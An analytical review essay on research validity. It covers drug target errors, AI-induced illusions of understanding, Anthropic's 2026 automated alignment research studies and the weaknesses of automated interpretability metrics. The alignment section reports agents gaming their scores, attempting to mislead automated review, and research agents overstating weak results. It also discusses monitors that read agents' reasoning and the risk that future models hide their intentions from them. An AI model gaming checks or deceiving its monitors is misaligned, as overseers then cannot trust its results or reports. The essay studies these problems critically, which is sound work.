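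Jörg Eder and colleagues extended the count to 2013 and reached a different conclusion. Of the 113 new kinds of drug they counted, including biological ones such as antibodies, they traced 78 to work on a chosen target. Another 33 began without a target. Of those, 25 started from compounds whose effects researchers already knew, and only eight came from phenotypic screening in the strict sense.

The later cut-off date favours target-based research, because a programme started in the 1990s often took more than ten years to produce a drug. Eder's group also used a narrower definition of phenotypic screening. We can't tell from either count which approach is more productive, because nobody knows how many programmes of each kind failed. But even on Eder's figures, the research behind more than a quarter of these drugs began without a target hypothesis.

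Believing that a drug acts on the wrong target can be worse than not knowing its target. Ann Lin and colleagues (2019) used gene editing to remove the supposed protein targets of several cancer drugs in development or human trials. The cancer cells grew normally without those proteins, and the drugs killed them just as well, so the earlier research was right that the drugs killed cancer cells but wrong about how.

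The earlier evidence for these targets had come mostly from chemical inhibitors and from RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity. Both can affect proteins other than the intended one, so experiments using them could agree and still be wrong. Lin's group grew cells that resisted one drug, OTS964, and looked for the mutation that protected them. This led them to the drug's real target, a different protein called CDK11.

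The study covered too few drugs to show how common the problem is, but it does show that a wrong explanation can do harm. If doctors choose patients for a trial because their tumours make a lot of the supposed target, they may pick people the drug will not help and turn away others it would.

### Feeling that one understands

The researchers who were wrong about their drugs' targets presumably felt they understood the drugs. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools will make this kind of mistake more common, and that better tools alone will not prevent it.

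Nobody can know everything, so scientists rely on other people's expertise and have to decide whom to trust. Experiments suggest that people trust AI most on tasks that seem objective, need careful thought and involve a heavy workload, and much research fits that description. Scientists also have reason to want help with a literature too large to read and data too complex to analyse by hand. Messeri and Crockett therefore expect scientists to treat AI as a trusted colleague.

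The next premise is that people confuse knowledge they have access to with knowledge they have. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although nobody had explained it to them. Other studies found that people overestimate their knowledge after searching the internet, and that students do the same after answering test questions with AI. The effect is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may therefore come to believe they know how the phenomenon works.

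Messeri and Crockett also argue that if AI makes some kinds of research much faster, whole fields will do more of those kinds and less of the others. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common than direct measurements of behaviour because they were easy to put on a website. With enough new results coming in, researchers may not notice that they have stopped asking certain questions. They may also take a tool to be neutral when it reflects assumptions from its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett conclude that science could "produce more but understand less".

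The experiments support the claim about individuals well, but they mostly tested ordinary people and students on short tasks. Specialists might judge their own understanding better, at least within their field. Messeri and Crockett accept that the risk may be low when people use AI for work they could do themselves, such as writing code, but add that competent users can still narrow a field because everyone adopts whatever makes them productive.

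A more serious difficulty is that these illusions are much older than AI, as Messeri and Crockett acknowledge. Without AI, psychiatrists built an elaborate account of how a serotonin gene influences depression, though the gene had no detectable effect on it. To show that AI makes the problem worse, Messeri and Crockett would need to compare research done with and without it, and they have no such comparison.

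Genetics gives mixed evidence on whether a dominant method narrows a field. Genome-wide searches widened the range of genes that researchers considered, but drew attention away from the rare variants that genotyping chips miss. Geneticists knew about this narrowing and turned to sequencing to correct it.

AI has also changed since Messeri and Crockett wrote. They mainly considered tools that make predictions or generate text and data, but agents that run experiments can change the supposed cause and see what happens. That could produce much better explanations than a model that only finds patterns. Readers may still not understand those explanations. A fluent account of why a training method works, or of what happens inside a model, may give them the same unearned confidence as learning that some scientist has understood it.

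Readers can check whether they understand a finding by predicting the result of an experiment before they see it. Someone who understands why a training method makes a model more honest should be able to say roughly what will happen if the developer halves the training data or uses a different model. If their predictions are no better than those of a colleague who has seen only the headline result, the explanation has not given them much understanding, however clear it seemed.

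## Alignment methods found by AI agents

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents searched for better ways to train other models. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. Every method got a score on the same measure, and the researchers followed up on the ones that scored highest.

The agents' best methods scored far higher than human researchers had. The significance of this result depends on how many methods the agents tried, how well the scores reflect the behaviour that matters, and how independent the checks were.

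### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task being supervised. Researchers study this problem with an analogy called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model stands in for the human and labels the training examples, making many mistakes. A more capable model then learns from those labels. If it copies the labels exactly, it copies the mistakes too, so the aim is to get it to perform as well as if the labels had been correct.

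In the April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

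The teacher and student were both small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

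The agents had advantages in this comparison. They could invent new methods and start from the humans' code, while the humans only adjusted existing methods. The agents also worked several times as many hours. But a team that wants a better method mostly cares whether it can get one for $18,000, and on this measure it could.

The agents worked best with a little direction. Each one got a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse.

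### When the test guides the search

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. They used these test scores to choose the method, so the winning method's score was partly luck. The test set would have given a fair estimate for a method chosen beforehand.

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the teacher gets 65% right, and correct labels would bring the student to 75%. An agent tries 500 methods that would all get 70% in the long run, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. Some will do better on these particular questions by chance, and if the methods' mistakes are unrelated, the best will typically get about 74.4%, a PGR of 0.94. Similar methods tend to fail on the same questions, but even if this halves the spread of their scores, the best would still have a PGR of about 0.72.

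Methods chosen because they scored highest tend to look better than they are, a problem known in genome-wide studies as the winner's curse. Limiting the number of submissions was not a practical fix, because Wen and colleagues found that only a limit of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours stopped agents from exploiting the scoring. They recommend testing the winning methods on entirely new datasets instead.

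The researchers applied two of the methods to tasks where a model has to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

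The 0.94 is better evidence than the original 0.97 because it comes from a new dataset, whereas the 0.97 comes from the chat data on which the agents developed the method. The researchers could adjust the method's settings for each new dataset, so the 0.94 may still reflect some selection, but much less than in the original search.

When agents worked directly on the mathematics and coding tasks, they found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without any help from the teacher. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder questions the researchers had set aside, so harder questions from the same dataset would have been a weaker test.

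Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The full study identifies this as a method that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. The study reports no production test of the most effective method, which had scored 0.97.

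The method that failed on Sonnet 4 starts from the model's own preference between two replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect they could have measured the preferences better. One failed attempt with one method is little evidence of how often such methods will transfer, but it fits the researchers' observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of a particular dataset and model.

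### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train a specific bad behaviour out of a model, a task closer to a developer's everyday work. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour and, for each, a small open model that showed it.

A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. An agent would then propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip, get a score and post the result where the others could build on it. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

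The researchers scored each method on three to five tests per failure. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three tests scores 26%, compared with an ordinary average of 42%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero overall.

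The table gives the results for the winning methods, from the version of the study that Chen and colleagues first released.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
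| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
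| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Having learned from April, the researchers now required an agent to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it before training anything. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result. Like preregistration in genetics, this stops anyone from inventing a rationale afterwards. An AI monitor read the code to check that the method did not use test data or copy a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two did not match or if the paper left out details needed to repeat the work. Any change to the code required a new approval.

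The agents had no control over the data used to judge their methods. They never saw the test questions, and a separate program scored the trained models they submitted. For each failure, the researchers also kept one more test, which the agents did not know about, in an account that the agents' software could not read. At Duke, by contrast, outside reviewers had judged the chemotherapy signatures using data from the researchers under review.

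For all ten failures, the leading method did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. Some of these tests were more independent than others. The hidden test for prompt injection used a different kind of task, in which the model acts as an agent with tools. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised against, so any flaw in how that benchmark defines power seeking would affect the hidden test too.

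Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held. They chose among the leading methods by score on the hidden test, then used the same test to evaluate the chosen method on the larger model. The measured improvement is therefore a little optimistic, though it would be surprising if choosing among a few leading methods explained all ten improvements.

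### The comparison with human ideas

In the August study, the researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had already written a paper on one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures, which the researchers implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

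In its summary, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while humans closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several searches, but the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The difference is much smaller when the best of each are compared. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at about 68%, compared with 82% for the agents in the main search.

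The humans could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents got about 150 attempts, and this difference probably matters most. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. A method scores zero if it fails to improve a single test or does too much damage to the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

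The time the agents needed also reflects well on the humans. On jailbreaks, the agents trained and tested methods for 14.5 hours before one beat the best of seven human ideas, which a person had written down without running any experiments.

The agents' best score also benefits from luck because it is the highest of about 150 attempts. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it is. That could explain much of the agents' lead on deception, but not their lead on jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

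Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The difference in cost supports that view, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

They also started 30 new searches from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 searches in which agents chose their own direction. Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the search most methods came from one family. In the April study, different starting points had helped a great deal. The August agents had a literature survey that the April agents lacked, which may have made human suggestions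 redundant, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The agents mostly refined existing methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. When the researchers required new methods in two extra searches, the winners did as well as or better than those from the ordinary searches on the main score. In a separate audit, the new method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The ordinary search is therefore narrow enough to miss better methods sometimes, though two searches are too few to tell how often.

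### How well the scores track behaviour

When agents in the study searched with only one proxy, their gains mostly did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. Agents working on prompt injection were scored on a single test, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other tests of prompt injection, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different test. Every team improved its score on its own test, but on average no winning method did noticeably better on tests it had not been optimised for.

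As in drug screening, more searching could not make up for a poor proxy. Using several tests at once clearly helped, but it does not protect against a weakness they all share, and all three deception tests came from the same benchmark.

Petri, a testing tool, provided a better check. One AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in the model being tested, and a judge scores the worst thing the tested model does from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The main study did not use Petri to choose methods, so luck in the search could not inflate the Petri scores. Models trained with the winning methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure.

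The size of the improvement in audit scores varied a lot. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1 and slightly more than the 79% of the gap closed on the benchmarks. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the benchmark results alone would suggest that deception was largely fixed, and the audit does not support that.

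For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did as well as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The climb from the middle of the ranking to the top may have been mostly luck and quirks of the benchmarks, or the real improvement may have slowed down. With four methods for each failure, the researchers could not tell which.

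They also checked whether the methods had damaged the models' general abilities, using short tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The mathematics and instruction-following tests had only 200 questions each, so a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points on either side. A method failed the check only if the whole interval for its score lay below the original model's interval, so the check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

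With the winning methods, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but if the methods had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic's summary says that Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the study's appendix contradicts this.

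Drops just inside the limit are to be expected from a search like this. If a method can raise a model's safety score by weakening its ability to follow instructions, the best-scoring methods will tend to weaken it as much as the check allows. Something similar happened in two longer searches, in which agents worked for a week on larger models and tried to fix ten failures at once. These searches added a check against refusing harmless requests, because a model that refuses more looks safer. In the search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while the best rejected method scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too much. Of 73 rejections, 69 were for refusing too much. The best accepted method in each of the two searches had only just passed.

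The check on refusals worked because the researchers thought of it beforehand. No check would catch a side effect that nobody measures, and a longer search has more chances to find a method with one.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The plan to automate alignment work depends on each generation of agents being able to align the next. The August study includes a first attempt at this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. The best of the more than 50 solutions it tried closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

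The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison means little, because production training must address far more than ten failures and the early version had already benefited from part of that training.

The 65% also comes from the same kind of Petri audit that the agent was optimising against. In the main experiments, agents developed their methods with other tests, and Petri was an independent check. Here Petri scored every attempt, and no separate test confirmed the result. The number would probably be lower on a fresh audit, since methods developed on a single benchmark did badly elsewhere. However, this audit covered ten failures and was much broader than any of those benchmarks.

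The gap between the two models was also tiny, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on an index of general capability. The result makes it more plausible that a model can help train one slightly better than itself. The experiment did not test whether people could trust the outcome if the stronger model were trying to look safe.

### Gaming and the independence of the checks

In April, agents repeatedly found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

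In August, an AI monitor read the logs of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a second pass confirmed 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4%. None of the 39 was a winning method, and only one had reached the top three for its failure. Most were attempts to profit from chance variation in the scores. The others tried to get around the rules on training data or mislead the automated review. (Chance variation also helps whichever honest method comes out on top, so catching the cheats removes only part of the problem.)

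The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If a future model stops revealing its intentions, the measured rate could fall while the true rate rises.

Claude agents proposed the methods, and Claude models also did nearly all the checking. Claude monitors approved the code and searched the logs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the Petri audits of the small models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more similar mistakes than a group of people would. The agent, the monitor and the judge may therefore all make the same mistakes in identifying deception.

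The public benchmarks help here because other research groups built them and some use fixed scoring rules. People, or another company's model, could also easily score a sample of the audits. Carefully reading all 1,601 methods is impractical, but people could check the ten winners, which are the only ones a developer would use.

Both studies come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Their code is public, but no outside group seems to have published a replication. A later version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has the same main results but makes more modest claims. Its title drops the word "reliably", and its abstract now calls the human methods "one-shot". The original also said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The new version instead states that the researchers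 specify the tests in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

The best outside evidence is about research in which agents have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course.

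These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in the August study. The difference in results probably came from the task. An agent that can measure its progress every half hour does not need to judge whether an approach is worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, though, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach. Another company's model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Stronger models have come out since, so the failures may already be less common.

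### Methods that people can still follow

According to Wen and colleagues, people can still understand the methods that agents find, and checking them takes far less time than inventing them would. One of the April methods, with a PGR of 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a slower rate. The reasoning, that the teacher is more likely to be right when it is confident, is easy to follow.

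Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, ranks the training examples mainly by how well the teacher's labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples, then discards the bottom half. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but it plausibly works because a label that disagrees with those of all similar examples is more likely to be a mistake.

In the August study, the best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' best idea were nearly the same. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without it. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything it was told. A specialist could follow either paper. The agents' methods became more complicated as each search went on, but the added complexity seems to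 have contributed little, because among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complicated ones scored no better.

A reader can follow a method without knowing why it works. The explanations in the papers give the agents' reasoning before any result, so they are hypotheses, and a high score does not confirm them. To learn which part of a method matters, someone has to change one part and see what happens. Chen and colleagues did this for sycophancy by restricting which techniques the agents could use. With ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When agents could also train the model to match the probabilities that a less sycophantic version of itself gives to each next word, they reached 18.7%. With no restrictions, they reached 26.4%, mostly by adjusting the model's internal signals to make that version less sycophantic.

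The agents quickly found this explanation, which is real but partial. Geneticists took years to find a similar one for the obesity variants near FTO. The agents' evidence comes from one search per condition, so the exact figures could easily change, but the increase from 4.5% to 18.7% is probably too large to be chance.

Wen and colleagues think that if developers reward agents only for results, agents will eventually produce methods that people cannot easily verify, and science will be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They call this possibility "alien science". Anthropic adds that these methods might also be corrupted in ways that people would struggle to notice.

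As a remedy, they suggest training agents to produce legible work. But legibility would then need a score too, and the obvious one is how clear readers find an explanation. An agent could raise that score by explaining its method better, or by leaving out details that make the true explanation hard to follow.

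## Whether automated interpretability can be checked

Since 2023, interpretability researchers have used language models to write explanations of what parts of a model do, and have scored those explanations automatically. Most of these scores measure how well an explanation predicts when a part becomes active. An explanation can predict this well and still be wrong about what the part does.

### Features and circuits

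A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. A neuron is one position in one of these lists. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that track a single concept, such as legal terminology. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a recognisable procedure, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence.

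The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It approximates each list of activations *x* as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is the combination of neurons that makes up one feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is. Training pushes most of the *z* values to zero, so only a few features account for any one piece of text. An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand.

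### Scoring a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the labelling of single neurons. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. It then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of sample passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

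*Language models can explain neurons in language models* presents scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model it studied. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reports that most explanations scored poorly but that over 1,000 neurons had one scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards automating alignment research.

A wrong description can get a perfect score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it and reveals the mistake is about 0.5%.

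Huang and colleagues tested 300 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the texts that fitted its description, and the description fitted only 50% of the texts that the neuron responded to.

A description can also be right about when a neuron is active but wrong about what it causes. Suppose a neuron responds only to full stops. The description "full stops" would get a perfect score, but a reader could still be wrong to conclude that the neuron makes the model capitalize the next word. The neuron might be counting sentences, as OpenAI points out, or it might do nothing. Testing the description on more text cannot settle this, so a researcher has to switch the neuron off and see whether the model still uses capitals.

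Huang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activity they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, replacing the activity of the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as doing so for random ones. Replacing the activity of neurons chosen because they tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the descriptions had missed neurons that mattered.

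Moving from neurons to features did not solve this problem. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to sentences about business competition but makes the model write about war when someone amplifies it. The feature probably helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that would be hard to guess from the inputs alone.

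They also asked a judge model to read a feature's description and pick which of three texts was written while that feature was amplified, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one set of features, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions based on inputs and 56.5% with descriptions based on the words a feature promotes. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence did best overall, and the extra evidence is easy to collect, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

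### Explanations of random networks

A neural network learns by adjusting weights that start out random, so an explanation of a network whose weights are still random cannot describe anything it has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this as a test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had another model describe a sample of the autoencoders' features and scored the descriptions.

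In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, though the gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers kept the trained model but replaced each word's numerical code with new random noise every time the word appeared.

Descriptions of features in random networks can be correct. Text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. If a feature in such a network responds to the word "Paris", then "Paris" is a correct description, but it tells us nothing about what training did. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those from trained networks became more abstract in later layers. They therefore conclude that the usual scores barely reflect this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

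Later studies have mostly supported this. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores on a random network, but its features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point. Retraining therefore exposes some of these false discoveries, although the score doesn't.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on trained language models while holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal autoencoders. The remaining parts could still adapt, which may partly explain the similar scores. But the researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this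 data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

The scoring also has weaknesses. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scoring model that never saw the explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with them, presumably because the test passages gave away much of the answer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that most of the variation in scores comes from choices such as which texts to use, which examples to sample and how to word the explanation. An agent that searched for the best autoencoder by maximising such a score could easily raise it without improving the explanations.

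Tests that intervene on the network are better, but some can also give false positives on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. Geneticists solved that part of the problem with a stricter significance threshold, and interpretability researchers can do the same.

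A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. Suppose a network has two routes to the same answer, either of which is enough. A researcher who switches off only the first will see no change, because the second still produces the answer, and may wrongly conclude that the first does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with a randomised network, but accepts that this would not settle which of several good explanations is right. To choose between them, researchers need more targeted interventions, such as switching off both routes together.

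### Agents that choose their own experiments

Newer systems do more than label features. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and investigates circuits. They chose six circuit analyses published by human researchers and told the agent which components were in each circuit, but not what each component did.

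The best-known task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, read the results and repeated the process. It could see which earlier words a component drew on, or swap in the output the component gave for a different sentence. It ran about 14 such operations per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published ones.

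The agent came fairly close to the human experts. But a simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one pass, did about as well. Either choosing experiments hardly helped, or the comparison with published answers could not detect the benefit. (*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that testing competing hypotheses did improve on one-pass explanations, though for single features and with different measures.)

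Matching the published answers was also not very hard. The six analyses had between two and seven groups of components, and with only two groups, a random guess would be right half the time.

The published answers may also be wrong. Human researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

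An agent may also already know the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John task without giving it any data, it listed the individual components and their roles. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and its answers were imperfect and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports would probably not have suspected that it knew the circuit. For another task, Claude did not appear to know the published analysis but guessed a similar procedure from the task alone.

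To see whether Claude was relying only on memory, the researchers mixed shuffled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so it was not relying only on memory. Below that level its accuracy changed little, which could mean that Claude was filling gaps from memory or that it could still make out the pattern.

Haklay and colleagues then proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the two components. For each component, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

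(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the component fits its group well, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table gives the average for the five tasks tested this way.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
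| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better than chance on every task but, on average, worse than the experts. On the last task it was closer to chance than to the experts, so this test does not support the apparent parity between them. The experts' groups for coloured objects scored barely above zero, which is another reason not to treat published answers as the truth.

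The swap test checks the groups but not the descriptions. A group's components could be interchangeable even if the agent is wrong about what they do. The test also doesn't rule out memorisation, because an agent that recited the published groups would get the same score as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### MechEvalAgent

Published answers can't help us judge new research. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent built to judge such research. It reads a project's report, inspects its code and data, and runs the code. It fills in a checklist on whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

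The trial covered 30 interpretability projects. Human researchers had done ten of them. In another ten, an agent had repeated a known result, and in the remaining ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. The first figure overstates the problem because MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. It also counted coding errors that the research agent had fixed a few steps later. The figure is therefore not comparable with the failure rate of the microarray papers, where analysts often could not reproduce a result at all.

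Some failures were serious. One agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" a proposed circuit, although the circuit alone achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. Another calculated a key figure from only the first 20 examples without saying so. None of the 20 agent projects properly reported statistical uncertainty, while six of the ten human ones did. The human projects had problems too, including published experiments with missing code.

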